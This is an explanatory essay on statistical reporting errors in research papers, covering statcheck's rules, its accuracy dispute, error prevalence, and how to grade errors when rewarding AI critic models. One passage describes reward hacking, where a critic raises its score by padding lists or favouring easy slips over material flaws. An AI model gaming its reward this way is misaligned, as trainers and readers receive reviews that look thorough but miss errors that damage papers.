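# Which errors in a research paper matter: grading inconsistencies by their effect on the paper's claims, and rewarding AI critics for finding them

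## Background: reported numbers, automatic checks and critics trained by reward

Software can find some of the errors in scientific papers. The simplest tools extract reported numbers from the text, redo a calculation and list the results that don't match. A newer kind of tool, the critic, is an AI model that reads a paper and lists its faults in prose. Developers can train a critic by giving each list of faults it produces a numerical score, called a reward. Someone has to decide how much each fault should count toward that score, since some errors remove the evidence for a paper's conclusions while others leave the conclusions unchanged.

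An invented paper shows the difficulty. Fifteen students go for a ten-minute walk while fifteen others sit in a room, and then all thirty try to memorise forty words. The authors state in the abstract that walking improves recall. Their only supporting result is that the walkers remembered more words, t(28) = 1.70, p = .01. In a later paragraph on whether the two groups were alike to begin with, they report no difference in age, t(28) = 0.32, p = .715.

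Both p-values are wrong because two digits were swapped in each. The age result should read p = .751, a correction that changes nobody's opinion of the experiment. The recall result should read p = .10, which by the usual convention would have left the paper with no finding to put in its abstract. If a critic reports both misprints, how much reward should it get for each?

### What a significance test reports

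A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect. Here the null hypothesis is that walking makes no difference to recall. The test statistic measures how far the data lie from what that hypothesis predicts. For two groups the usual statistic is t, the difference between the group averages divided by its standard error. The standard error estimates how much the difference would vary by chance from one batch of students to the next. If the walkers recalled 24.4 words on average and the sitters 21.0, and the standard error is 2.0, then t = 3.4 / 2.0 = 1.70.

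The 28 in parentheses is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information left after the researchers have made their estimates. Each quantity they estimate from the data uses up one piece (Lazic, 2010, *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*), so 30 students minus two group averages leaves 28. The degrees of freedom matter because small samples produce large values of t by chance more often than large samples do. A t of 2.1 gives a p-value of .045 with 28 degrees of freedom but .069 with 8.

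The p-value is the probability that t would land at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the test were correct. For t = 1.70 on 28 degrees of freedom, that probability is about one in ten, so p = .10. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress the other assumptions, because a small p-value can also come from a breach of the study protocol, or from researchers choosing which analysis to present after seeing the results. They also warn against the most natural misreading, that the p-value is the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Here, p = .10 does not mean that there is a ten per cent chance that walking is useless, because the calculation assumes the null hypothesis and so can't also give its probability.

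By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is .05 or lower. They should fix that cut-off before they see the data. The American Statistical Association's 2016 statement, *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar), describes how researchers treat significance as a licence to claim a finding. It objects that a conclusion does not turn from false to true as p crosses .05, and that a p-value measures neither the size of an effect nor its importance. The walking paper nevertheless relied on that licence, claiming a finding because it had p = .01.

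The sentence that reports the recall result also contains the means of checking it. Once t and the degrees of freedom are on the page, the p-value follows from a fixed formula,

p = 2 × P(T ≥ |t|),

where T follows the t-distribution with the stated degrees of freedom and the factor of 2 covers both directions. A spreadsheet can do this. Polanin and Nuijten (2018), in *Verifying the accuracy of statistical significance testing in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews*, note that the three elements of such a result fit together so closely that any two of them give the third. A reader with no data, no contact with the authors and no knowledge of memory research can therefore establish that t(28) = 1.70 and p = .01 cannot both be right. Two reported numbers in that position form an inconsistency. Psychology journals commonly require a standard format for test results, which makes them easy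 for a program to find, and statcheck, a free tool that Nuijten and Polanin (2020), in *statcheck*, describe, runs the calculation over whole articles.

The calculation can't identify which number is wrong. We know the misprints in the walking paper are in the p-values only because the example was set up that way. In a real paper, the t might be the misprint. A t of 2.76 on 28 degrees of freedom does give p = .01, and if that was the true value, the headline claim holds and the error is only a typing mistake. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, say that without the raw data it is often impossible to tell which of the numbers is wrong. So the same inconsistency can be harmless or fatal to the headline claim, depending on facts that the sentence reporting the result doesn't include.

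### How a score shapes a critic

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. The critic reads a paper and writes a list of criticisms. A score comes back. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that lists like the high-scoring ones become more probable and lists like the low-scoring ones less so, and the cycle repeats over many papers. In symbols, the algorithm looks for the model that maximises

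average reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the second term, weighted by a constant β, keeps the model from drifting too far from the one that training began with. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the objective in this form for rewards that come from an automatic check.

The model gets no explanation of why a list scored well, so if longer lists score better, it learns to write longer lists, whether or not anyone wanted that. In a common version of this loop, the model writes several lists for the same paper, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average. If every list gets the same score, the model learns nothing from the comparison. For example, one review of the walking paper might report only the age misprint and another only the recall misprint. If any real error earns one point, the two reviews tie, and training does not move the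 critic towards either.

The score can come from a person, from a reward model (a second AI model that judges the critic's output) or from a program. People are slow and expensive, and they disagree. Reward models are faster, but they make mistakes, and a critic in training will drift towards whatever they overrate. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on this kind of training, lists three advantages of programmed checks: they are cheap to run, they return the same score every time, and they are hard to game as long as passing the check is the same as reaching the goal. Recomputing a p-value has the first two properties, and its result is also hard to dispute. Referees can disagree at length about whether a control group was adequate, but they have little room to disagree about whether a t statistic of 1.70 on 28 degrees of freedom gives a two-sided p-value of .10.

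Problems start with the last condition on Verma's list. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) says that a program's verdict is exact in mathematics and code, but nearly everywhere else it is a proxy for what the trainers want. Where it is a proxy, a model can raise its score while the real objective gets worse, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a milder version of this point, saying that automatic rewards are less noisy than human judgements but usually capture only a narrow notion of quality.

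A p-value check can establish exactly whether two numbers agree, but not whether a disagreement makes the paper any worse, which depends on what the paper builds on the result. The program can detect that .01 and .10 lie on opposite sides of .05, but not that the abstract relies on the recall test while nothing relies on the age test. Verma observes that, in general, a model trained on a reward with several parts learns to increase whichever part is easiest to increase. A misprint in a side analysis is much easier to find than a flaw in the argument.

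The check also misses serious errors when the reported numbers agree with each other. Lazic gives a hypothetical example in which researchers test ten rats on three days each, but treat the thirty measurements as thirty independent animals. They report t(28) = 2.1, p = .045, and the p-value is correct for those numbers. But with only ten rats, the test has 8 degrees of freedom and the p-value is .069, so the result is no longer significant. *Statistical heartburn*, a re-examination of four articles about pizza from one food-research laboratory, points out that a consistency check takes the test statistic and the degrees of freedom as given. It can't detect whether they were the right ones.

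### Precision, recall and F1

A critic's output is a list, so trainers need a score for lists. Precision is the share of the critic's points that are good. Recall is the share of the known good points that the critic finds. Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *PaperCritic*, a project that trains a model to review machine-learning papers, combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

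To see why the ordinary average isn't used, suppose a paper has four known serious faults and three critics review it. The first critic makes ten points and finds three of the faults. The second makes only one point, which is correct. The third makes forty points and finds all four faults.

| Critic | Points written | Faults found | Precision | Recall | Ordinary average | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
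| First | 10 | 3 of 4 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Second | 1 | 1 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Third | 40 | 4 of 4 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.18 |

The first critic ranks last on the ordinary average of precision and recall, behind one that flagged very little and one that flagged everything, but it ranks narrowly first on F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a critic can't make up for poor precision with high recall, or the other way round.

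To calculate recall, someone must supply a list of known faults, and no such list is complete. Ryu and colleagues note that a point with no match on their list may still be correct. Both measures also depend on what counts as "good", which their formulas don't define.

### Material errors, slips and false alarms

A material error is one whose correction would change or seriously weaken a claim the authors make. A main claim is one they present as their contribution, typically in the abstract or the conclusion. The recall misprint is a material error that damages a main claim, because once .01 is corrected to .10, the only evidence for that claim no longer meets the standard the authors were using.

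A slip is a real error whose correction would change no claim. The age misprint is a slip because replacing .715 with .751 leaves the two groups just as similar in age.

A false alarm is a reported error that is not an error. Suppose the critic adds a third complaint, that t(28) must be wrong because thirty students took part. The 28 is correct, because it is the number of students minus the two group averages that the test estimates. But the complaint sounds reasonable, and a hurried author might change the number.

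An error is material, rather than a slip, if correcting it changes what the paper can claim. The cause of the error doesn't matter, since the same clumsy typing produced both misprints, and neither does the size of the discrepancy. If the age result had been printed as .30 instead of .751, the number would have been far off, but the paper's claims would still have held.

A slip, unlike a false alarm, is a real fault that the author can fix. Checking a false alarm only wastes the author's time. A slip can also matter outside the paper. Nuijten and Polanin point out that researchers who pool results from many studies may calculate the size of an effect from a reported test statistic, so a misprint in that statistic can affect their average even if it never affected the original paper's conclusion. They add that inconsistencies can be signs of carelessness or of something worse.

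Ryu and colleagues sort review points in nearly the same way. They call a point sound if its premises are correct, and substantive if it raises a moderate to significant concern that a main claim, or the central evidence for it, may not hold. Points that are sound and substantive correspond to material errors, those that are only sound to slips, and those that are not sound to false alarms. The match is approximate because a review point can raise a doubt about the evidence without identifying a definite error. Their precision measure counts only points that are both sound and substantive, so a slip lowers it as much as a false alarm does. By that definition, a critic that submits all three complaints about the walking paper has a precision of one third, compared with two thirds if every true finding counts.

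## How a p-value check separates gross from minor inconsistencies

Correcting the recall misprint in the walking paper moves the p-value across the .05 threshold, but correcting the age misprint does not. An inconsistency is gross if the reported and recomputed p-values fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold, and minor otherwise. The program statcheck marks every inconsistency in its "Error" column and the gross ones in its "DecisionError" column.

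### Finding a result and recomputing it

The program converts an article from PDF or HTML to plain text, then searches for test results in American Psychological Association (APA) format. This format puts the degrees of freedom in parentheses after the test statistic, followed by a comma and the p-value. The version that Nuijten and colleagues used recognises t, F (which can compare several groups at once), r (a correlation), χ² (chi-squared, mostly for counts) and Z (the large-sample counterpart of t).

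The program doesn't check results in any other format. Böschen tested it on 187 short strings of text and reports in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (2024) that it skips a result with a semicolon in place of the comma, with square brackets, or with an effect size between the test statistic and the p-value. If the walking paper had read "t(28) = 1.70; p = .01", the program would have missed the misprint behind the paper's headline claim. It also misses most results in tables, because the degrees of freedom are often in the caption rather than beside the statistic.

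For each result it finds, the program computes a two-sided p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom. Nuijten, one of its developers, says in *The Integrity of Psychological Research*, an interview for the Association for Psychological Science, that they recompute the p-value because they had to choose some number. The program therefore treats the test statistic and the degrees of freedom as correct, although the misprint may be in one of them.

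### Allowing for rounding

Authors round their test statistics, so a printed t of 2.20 could stand for anything between 2.195 and 2.205. Debian's *error_test.R*, a source file from the copy of statcheck that the Linux distribution Debian supplies, handles this by computing two p-values, one for each end of the interval

t ± 0.5 / 10^d,

where d is the number of decimals in the printed statistic. For t(28) = 2.20 the two p-values are .0358 and .0366. Both round to .04, so an author who reports p = .03 has made an error. With one decimal fewer, t = 2.2 could be anything from 2.15 to 2.25, the p-values run from about .032 to .040, and p = .03 passes.

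The check catches fewer errors when the test statistic is rounded more coarsely. Debian's *test-error.R*, a list of cases that the program must classify correctly, includes t(28) = 2 reported with p = .02 and with p = .14. Neither counts as an error, because a t reported as 2 could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.5.

Authors also report p-values in different ways, each of which needs its own rule. The table combines the rules for inconsistencies with those for gross inconsistencies, which come from *decision_error_test.R*, another of statcheck's source files. "Range" means the p-values that rounding allows, and the threshold is statcheck's default of .05.

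| Printed as | Inconsistent if | Gross if, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| p = x | x is outside the range, after rounding the range to as many decimals as x | x and the recomputed p are on opposite sides of .05 |
| p < x | x is below the whole range | x is .05 or less and the recomputed p is above .05 |
| p > x | x is above the whole range | x is .05 or more and the recomputed p is .05 or less |
| ns (not significant) | .05 is above the whole range | always |

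A result must be inconsistent before it can count as grossly inconsistent. Nuijten and colleagues give the example of t(28) = 2.0, p < .05. The recomputed p-value is .055, but because t is rounded, the actual p-value could be anywhere from .0498 to .0613. Some of that range is below .05, so the check treats the result as consistent.

The program counts p = .05 itself as significant. Nuijten and colleagues checked 236 results reported as p = .05 and found that the authors had treated 94.3% of them as significant. Because of this rule, the program misses one kind of overstatement. The p-value for t(28) = 2.01 is .054, which correctly rounds to .05, so an author can report p = .05 and claim a significant effect without being flagged.

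### Three results worked through

| Printed result | Recomputed p | Range | Inconsistent | Gross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t(28) = 2.20, p = .03 | .036 | .0358 to .0366 | yes | no |
| t(28) = 1.90, p = .04 | .068 | .0671 to .0685 | yes | yes |
| t(28) = 1.90, p = .034 | .068 | .0671 to .0685 | yes | yes, if the test was two-sided |

The reported p = .03 in the top row is wrong, but it and the recomputed .036 are both below .05. In the middle row, the reported .04 is below the threshold and the recomputed .068 is above it. The bottom row's .034 is half of .068 to three decimals, which is what a correct one-sided test would give, even though it is further from .068 than the middle row's .04.

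The label depends on the significance threshold as well as the numbers. In a field with a threshold of .10, both .04 and .068 are significant, so the middle row becomes a minor inconsistency. Users can change statcheck's threshold, but the program doesn't look up which one a paper used.

The label also depends on how authors report their p-values. By the rules above, "p < .05" is inconsistent only if every p-value in the range is above .05, and "ns" is inconsistent only if every one is below .05. Both inconsistencies are gross, so a paper that reports its p-values only as "p < .05" or "ns" can't contain a minor one. Minor inconsistencies come from exact p-values and from other cut-offs, such as "p < .01" printed after t(28) = 2.20.

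### One-sided tests

A one-sided test counts only departures from the null hypothesis in the direction the researchers predicted in advance. If they predicted that walkers would remember more, and the walkers did, the one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one. For t(28) = 1.90, the one-sided p-value is .034.

To allow for one-sided tests, the program can search the whole article for "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional". If it finds one of these words, and the result would be consistent as a one-sided test, it accepts the result. The rule raises a false alarm when a paper describes a legitimate one-sided test in other words. It can also miss an error, because, as Pleunes (2025) points out in *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*, the word might refer to a different analysis.

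Many of these false alarms are flagged as gross inconsistencies. This happens to every undeclared one-sided test with a p-value between .025 and .05, because the two-sided p-value is twice as large and so above .05. A referee might want to look at these results anyway, since they are significant only because the test was one-sided. But the referee can't tell from the reported numbers whether a one-sided test was justified.

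If the effect goes against the prediction, the correct one-sided p-value is one minus half the two-sided value. For a t of the same size, that is .966. The program only checks for halving, so it also flags this correct result, but as a minor inconsistency because .966 and the two-sided value of .068 are both above .05.

### Corrected p-values and misread statistics

Researchers who run many tests are likely to get at least one small p-value by chance. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. Many authors instead multiply each p-value by the number of tests and keep the threshold at .05. This gives the same verdict, but the reported p-value no longer matches the one computed from the test statistic.

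Schmidt's (2016) main complaint in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* is that the program flags papers that correct their p-values appropriately and passes papers that omit necessary corrections. Suppose researchers run three tests and one of them gives t(28) = 2.20, so p = .0362. If they correct for the number of tests by multiplying this by three, they report p = .109 and no significant effect. The program recomputes p = .036 and flags a gross inconsistency. If they skip the correction and report p = .036, the program flags nothing.

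In 2016 a project was posting automatic statcheck reports on PubPeer, a public site for comments on papers. One report concerned an experiment by Schmidt, an experimental psychologist, and two co-authors, who had measured the same people under several conditions. The usual F test for such data assumes sphericity, which means that the differences between each pair of conditions have the same variance. When the data violate that assumption, the Huynh–Feldt correction multiplies the degrees of freedom by a factor between zero and one, which raises the p-value but leaves F unchanged. Schmidt says researchers customarily print the original degrees of freedom with the corrected p-value, which statcheck flags as an inconsistency.

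The program read 86 of the paper's 98 tests and flagged 18 of them. By Schmidt's count, 14 flags were false alarms and four were real mistakes. The program classed two of the 18 as gross inconsistencies. One was F(3, 21) = 3.37, p = .053, which it recomputed as .038, but the reported .053 was correct after the Huynh–Feldt correction. The other was F(1, 7) = 3.74, p = .035, which it recomputed as .094. Here the F value or the degrees of freedom had been misprinted, and the result was still significant.

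Nuijten and Polanin accept that the program flags such results, and ask authors to prevent this by printing the corrected degrees of freedom, or by dividing the significance threshold instead of multiplying the p-value. That would help with future papers, but a critic reading existing ones still has to work out which convention the authors followed, usually from the methods section.

Other false alarms occur because the program misreads the type of test. Böschen gave it 52 made-up results, each labelled with a different capital or lower-case letter, such as "A(12)=.3, p<.05". It detected 46 of them and treated 43 of those as chi-squared tests. It also misread R², the share of variation that a model explains, as a chi-squared statistic. R² can't exceed 1, and a chi-squared statistic that small on 12 degrees of freedom has a p-value of almost exactly 1, so the program flags a significant R²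 in this format as a gross inconsistency.

### The dispute over accuracy

The developers put statcheck's accuracy at 96.2% to 99.9%. Using the same data, Schmidt counters that only 60.4% of its flags are correct and that it finds about half of the real inconsistencies.

*The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (Nuijten, van Assen and colleagues, 2017) compared statcheck with hand-coded results from earlier research. The set contained 1,120 results from 48 psychology articles, according to Pleunes, whose bachelor's thesis reproduces the counts. Statcheck could read 685 of the results (61.2%). The table shows how it classified those 685, with precision calculated from the counts.

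| Flag | Search for one-sided wording | Correct flags | False alarms | Correctly passed | Missed | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any inconsistency | off | 34 | 26 | 625 | 0 | 96.2% | 56.7% |
| Any inconsistency | on | 29 | 19 | 632 | 5 | 96.5% | 60.4% |
| Any inconsistency, strict definition | on | 47 | 1 | 632 | 5 | 99.1% | 97.9% |
| Gross only | off | 8 | 6 | 671 | 0 | 99.1% | 57.1% |
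| Gross only | on | 7 | 0 | 677 | 1 | 99.9% | 100% |

Accuracy is the share of all 685 results that the program classified correctly. Most results are consistent, so a program that flagged nothing would still have classified 651 of the 685 correctly, an accuracy of 95%. Precision is more useful for deciding whether to believe a flag.

The two sides also count missed errors differently. The validity study reports a recall of 85.3% with the wording search on, because the program flagged 29 of the 34 inconsistencies among the results it could read. Schmidt puts recall at 51.8%, based on an estimated 27 missed errors. That estimate is consistent with the five errors the program read but didn't flag, plus about 22 more among the 435 results it couldn't read, if those were wrong as often as the results it could read. Schmidt's figure is the right one for estimating how many errors remain in a paper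 after a check.

The strict definition in the table raises precision from 60% to 98% by reclassifying 18 of the 19 false alarms as true inconsistencies. Seven were p-values printed as .000, which the APA's rules forbid because a p-value can't be exactly zero. The other 11 were Huynh–Feldt results reported with the original degrees of freedom. It's reasonable to call these reporting errors, since a reader can't reproduce the p-value from the numbers beside it. But they give no reason to doubt a finding, so 60% seems the more accurate figure for a critic whose job is to find errors that damage a paper.

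The gross flag did much better once the program searched for one-sided wording, with seven correct flags and no false alarms. I find this less impressive because the sample was small and selective. It had only eight gross inconsistencies, and the hand-coders had recorded only results reported as significant. Corrections raise p-values, so the false alarms they cause at the threshold mostly involve results reported as not significant, like Schmidt's .053, and the comparison included none of those.

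Schmidt and Nuijten and colleagues also disagreed about how often corrections cause trouble. Nuijten and colleagues had found the word "Bonferroni" in only 96 of 30,717 articles and concluded that corrections were too rare to matter. Schmidt searched a personal collection of about 800 papers and found it in 7.6%. The validity study acknowledged that corrections were more common than first estimated, but found that they didn't explain most of the flags. In a further set of articles, it linked 97 of 798 inconsistencies (12.2%) to a correction. The share was 33.3% for the Greenhouse–Geisser correction, a relative of Huynh–Feldt. Individual papers can fare much worse than the average. For example, 16 of the 17 flags in a second paper of Schmidt's were false alarms.

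Pleunes found that a table in the validity study listed five false alarms in a cell where the percentages implied one. The percentages were right, so the five was a slip.

Using a language model to find the results can raise the low detection rate. Pleunes built a version of the check in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, finds the results and ordinary code does the arithmetic. It was tested on 40 of the hand-coded articles, chosen to exclude those whose web version lacked tables containing results. It found 92.6% of 869 results and classified 97% to 99% correctly. The model also records whether a test was one-sided and whether the article reported a Huynh–Feldt factor, which the code then applies. Other corrections still cause false alarms.

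### Extending the check to tables

Tables are harder to read than sentences because the pieces of a result are scattered. The coefficient might be in one cell, with its standard error in brackets beside it and its p-value shown only as an asterisk explained in a footnote. *Extraction of tabulated statistical results with tableParser* (Böschen, 2026) describes a program that puts these pieces together and then checks the p-values.

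The program divides gross inconsistencies by direction. A "false positive" is a result that the paper reports as significant when the recomputed p-value is not, and a "false negative" is the reverse. A false positive here is an error in the paper, not a false alarm by the program. An inconsistency that doesn't cross the significance threshold is a "numeric inconsistency". In one of Böschen's examples, a coefficient of −0.18 has a standard error of 0.10 and two asterisks, for p < .01. Dividing the coefficient by its standard error gives −1.8, which on a normal distribution corresponds to p = .072, so the program labels the result a false positive.

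The program ignores differences of up to .02 unless the threshold lies between the two p-values. It therefore does not flag t(28) = 2.20 with p = .03, which statcheck marks as a minor inconsistency. But it flags even a tiny difference that crosses the threshold, so if a paper reports .0501 and the recomputed value is .0499, the program labels the result a "false negative". Böschen describes no allowance for a rounded test statistic, so the program would presumably label t(28) = 2.0 with p < .05 a false positive, although statcheck passes it.

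In another of Böschen's examples, a misplaced decimal point, wherever it came from, changes the label. A coefficient of 0.12 has a reported p-value of .075. The printed table gives its standard error as .06, but the program's output lists 0.6. With 0.6, the p-value is .84 and the label is "numeric inconsistency". With .06, the p-value would be .046 and the result would be a false negative, which is a more serious class.

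The program gives a warning when a footnote mentions a correction for multiple tests, but it doesn't adjust the p-values. Böschen advises against comparing corrected p-values with uncorrected ones.

### A check with no significance threshold

Both programs can grade an inconsistency because a p-value comes with a threshold, which most reported numbers lack. The GRIM test (Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means), by Nicholas Brown and James Heathers, checks whether a reported mean is arithmetically possible. Suppose 20 people answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 5, and the paper reports a mean of 3.47. The answers add up to a whole number, so their mean must be a multiple of 1/20, or .05. The closest possible means are 69/20 = 3.45 and 70/20 = 3.50, so the reported mean can't be right.

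Like a p-value check, GRIM can't show which number is wrong. The mean might be a misprint, or one person might have skipped the question, since 66/19 is 3.47. The test also catches fewer errors as samples grow, because with 100 or more people, every mean printed to two decimals is possible.

The test is also harder to automate. Pleunes tried, but the program found few of the true cases because the mean, the sample size and the fact that the answers were whole numbers often appear in different parts of a paper. The model was also poor at identifying which means the test applies to.

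GRIM shows that a mean of 3.47 is impossible, but whether the error matters depends on numbers GRIM doesn't use. Suppose the paper compares these 20 people with 20 others whose mean is 3.00, and the standard error of the difference is 0.235. If the true mean is 3.45, then t(38) = 1.91 and p = .063. If it is 3.50, then t(38) = 2.13 and p = .040, which is significant. With a standard error of 0.10, both means give a significant result, so the misprint is harmless.

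## How common each kind is, and which way the errors lean

The largest count of inconsistencies comes from psychology. Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles that eight psychology journals published between 1985 and 2013. The program found 258,105 readable results in 16,695 of them. Of those 16,695 articles, 49.6% contained at least one inconsistency and 12.9% contained a gross one. Of the individual p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent.

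These articles contained 21,380 minor inconsistencies and 3,581 gross ones, or about six to one. If a critic reported every inconsistency, most of the errors on its list would not change whether a result is statistically significant.

### Rates per result and rates per paper

The rates per paper are higher because papers report many results, and a single error is enough to put a paper in the count. If every result had the same chance q of being inconsistent, independently of the others, a paper with n results would contain at least one inconsistency with probability

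1 − (1 − q)^n.

The median article had 11 results. With q = 1.4%, the formula gives a 14% chance of at least one gross inconsistency, close to the observed 12.9%. With q = 9.7%, it gives a 67% chance of an inconsistency of any kind, well above the observed 49.6%. Some of that gap arises because articles vary in length, but the gap also suggests that inconsistencies cluster in some papers.

*Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* describes an extreme case in which statcheck flagged all 15 chi-squared tests in one article, nine of them as gross inconsistencies. One test was reported as χ²(120) = 9.8, p = .002, but a chi-squared of 9.8 with 120 degrees of freedom gives p = 1. The researchers suspected wrong degrees of freedom, among other possibilities, and left the article out of their averages. Perhaps the 120 was the number of participants, since a chi-squared of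 9.8 with one degree of freedom does give p = .002. In that case, a habit of reporting the sample size as the degrees of freedom could account for all 15 flags.

Journals can rank differently depending on whether we count the articles with an inconsistency or the share of results that are inconsistent. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had the highest share of articles with an inconsistency (57.6%), but on average only 9.0% of the results in an article were inconsistent, one of the lowest rates. Its articles had 23 results on average. Articles in the PLOS journals averaged 13 results, of which 14.0% were inconsistent. *Statistical Errors in Primary Studies* recommends counting by study instead of by paper, because papers with several studies usually report more statistics.

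The number of results per article also affects trends. In the five journals with data for the whole period, the chance that a given result was inconsistent stayed level or fell. But in two of those journals, the number of results per article rose from 10–15 to about 30, and the share of articles with an inconsistency also rose.

### Counts in other fields

The newest large count is from linguistics. In *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics* (2025), Etemady and Roettger ran statcheck on 13,065 articles from 13 journals and found nearly the same rates as in psychology. The table also includes two smaller counts that Nuijten and colleagues collected from earlier work.

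| Field | Results checked | Inconsistent | Gross | Papers with any inconsistency | Papers with a gross one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, eight journals | 258,105 | 9.7% | 1.4% | 49.6% | 12.9% |
| Linguistics | 82,991 | 12.6% | 1.5% | 49% | 12% |
| Spanish psychology journals | 1,212 | 12.2% | 2.3% | 48.0% | 17.6% |
| Medicine | 244 | 11.5% | 0.4% | 31.5% | not given |

The medical rate for gross inconsistencies rests on a single error. In experimental philosophy, 67 of 173 articles (38.7%) had at least one inconsistency.

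Errors in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, can mislead more readers than errors in a single study. Nuijten and Polanin checked 402 meta-analyses from the social sciences, but statcheck could read results in only 87. They found an inconsistency in 34 of those 87 (39.1%) and a gross one in seven (8%). In an earlier report on one group of these meta-analyses, they treat some errors as unavoidable because people copy the numbers by hand from a statistics program into a word processor.

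All these statcheck counts include some false alarms, which may be more common among the gross inconsistencies. Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2023), in *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology*, checked every flag that statcheck raised in 313 psychology papers. Of 58 gross flags, 14 were false alarms (24%), compared with 26 of 319 minor flags (8%). The validity study found no false alarms among its gross flags, but it had only seven. If 24% of the gross flags in the eight-journal count were also false alarms, the true rate of gross inconsistencies would be about 1.1% instead of 1.4%.

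### The lean towards significance

In the eight-journal count, 1.56% of the results reported as significant were grossly inconsistent, compared with 0.97% of those reported as non-significant. The rate was higher for significant results in seven of the journals and equal in the eighth.

How strong this lean looks depends on the denominator. The totals imply about 3,080 gross inconsistencies in favour of significance and 510 against it, or six to one. But authors reported nearly four times as many significant results as non-significant ones, so the rates differ much less than the counts. If we group results by their recomputed p-values instead, about 5.6% of the non-significant ones were reported as significant, while only 0.3% of the significant ones were reported as non-significant.

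The fair comparison depends on where the misprints are, which we can't tell from the printed numbers. It would be 5.6% against 0.3% if they were all in the p-values, because the recomputed verdicts would then be correct, and 1.56% against 0.97% if they were all in the test statistics, because the printed verdicts would then be correct.

Nuijten and colleagues also calculate that 76.6% of the reported p-values were significant but only 74.4% of the recomputed ones, and attribute the 2.2-percentage-point difference to gross inconsistencies. Gross inconsistencies make up only 1.4% of the p-values, so they can't explain all of it. The rest presumably comes from results that statcheck accepts even though the recomputed value is above .05, such as declared one-sided tests.

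Later data did not show the same lean. Nuijten, Borghuis and colleagues (2017), in *Journal data sharing policies and statistical reporting inconsistencies in psychology*, pooled about 79,000 results from three new studies and found gross inconsistencies in 1.26% of the significant results and 1.23% of the non-significant ones. The choice of journals may explain this, because about two thirds of the pooled results came from PLOS journals and *Frontiers in Psychology*, which had also shown little or no lean in the eight-journal count.

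In linguistics, 68% of the gross inconsistencies were in results reported as significant. Etemady and Roettger read this as a bias towards significance, although one that has shrunk over the years. But the 68% should be compared with the share of all results that are reported as significant. In psychology, that share was about 79%. If it is the same in linguistics, an equal error rate for significant and non-significant results would put about 79% of the gross inconsistencies among results reported as significant, more than the 68% observed.

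### Three explanations for the lean

Authors may round p-values down to get a paper published. In a survey that Nuijten and colleagues cite, about one in five psychologists admitted to doing this. Nuijten told APS that a p-value of .06 reported as below .05 makes her "a little bit suspicious", although the change in the evidence is tiny. A much larger discrepancy can be innocent, for example when someone types t = 1.5 instead of 10.5.

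Authors may also check disappointing results more carefully than welcome ones. If so, they are more likely to recheck the output and catch a misprint that makes a result non-significant than one that makes it significant. The remaining errors would then lean toward significance, even if nobody intended it.

Or the errors may be evenly balanced in submitted papers, and journals then accept more of the papers in which an error happened to produce a significant result. Nuijten (2016), in an essay for journal editors, calls this publication bias the most prominent of the possible causes.

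Most inconsistencies are minor, and an author gains nothing by reporting .37 instead of .38, so most are probably accidents. For the gross ones, all three explanations predict an excess of false significance in published papers. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need the original output, successive drafts, or the manuscripts that journals rejected. They would also need to know which result the authors wanted, since authors sometimes want a non-significant one, as with the age comparison in the walking paper.

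Etemady and Roettger read the sentence around one gross inconsistency in each of 164 articles to see whether its wording agreed with the printed p-value or the recomputed one. They could interpret 155 of the sentences. In 132 (85%), the wording agreed with the printed p-value. In the other 23 it agreed with the recomputed one, so the printed p-value was probably a typing mistake. Etemady and Roettger call the 132 true decision inconsistencies, but that is an upper limit, because if the misprint was in the test statistic, the printed p-value and the sentence about it were both right.

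Nuijten, Borghuis and colleagues tested indirectly for deliberate rounding, reasoning that authors who had knowingly turned .06 into "below .05" might be less willing to share their data. Of the 106 papers with such a result, seven (6.6%) had shared data, compared with 8.6% of papers without a gross inconsistency. At the 8.6% rate we would expect nine, a difference of two papers.

Haste could also cause errors, although it wouldn't by itself explain why they lean one way. *Comparing the prevalence of statistical reporting inconsistencies in COVID-19 preprints* tested this on the premise that researchers working on COVID-19 were under more time pressure than others. Their preprints had no more inconsistencies than those in the comparison group.

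### Journals that run the check before publication

In July 2016 *Psychological Science* began running statcheck on manuscripts that had reached extended review and telling authors about any inconsistencies. The *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* also adopted the program. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (Nuijten and Wicherts, 2024) compared these two journals with two similar ones that had not adopted it, before and after the change. The preregistered analysis covered more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 statistics. Inconsistencies overall and gross inconsistencies both fell considerably more steeply in the adopting journals.

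The comparison journals help rule out an improvement across psychology as the explanation. But nobody assigned journals to the program at random, and an editor who adopts statcheck may be tightening other standards too. *Psychological Science* had been awarding badges for open data and other open practices since 2014. A journal known for open practices may also attract more careful authors. Nuijten and Wicherts call their support for the program preliminary.

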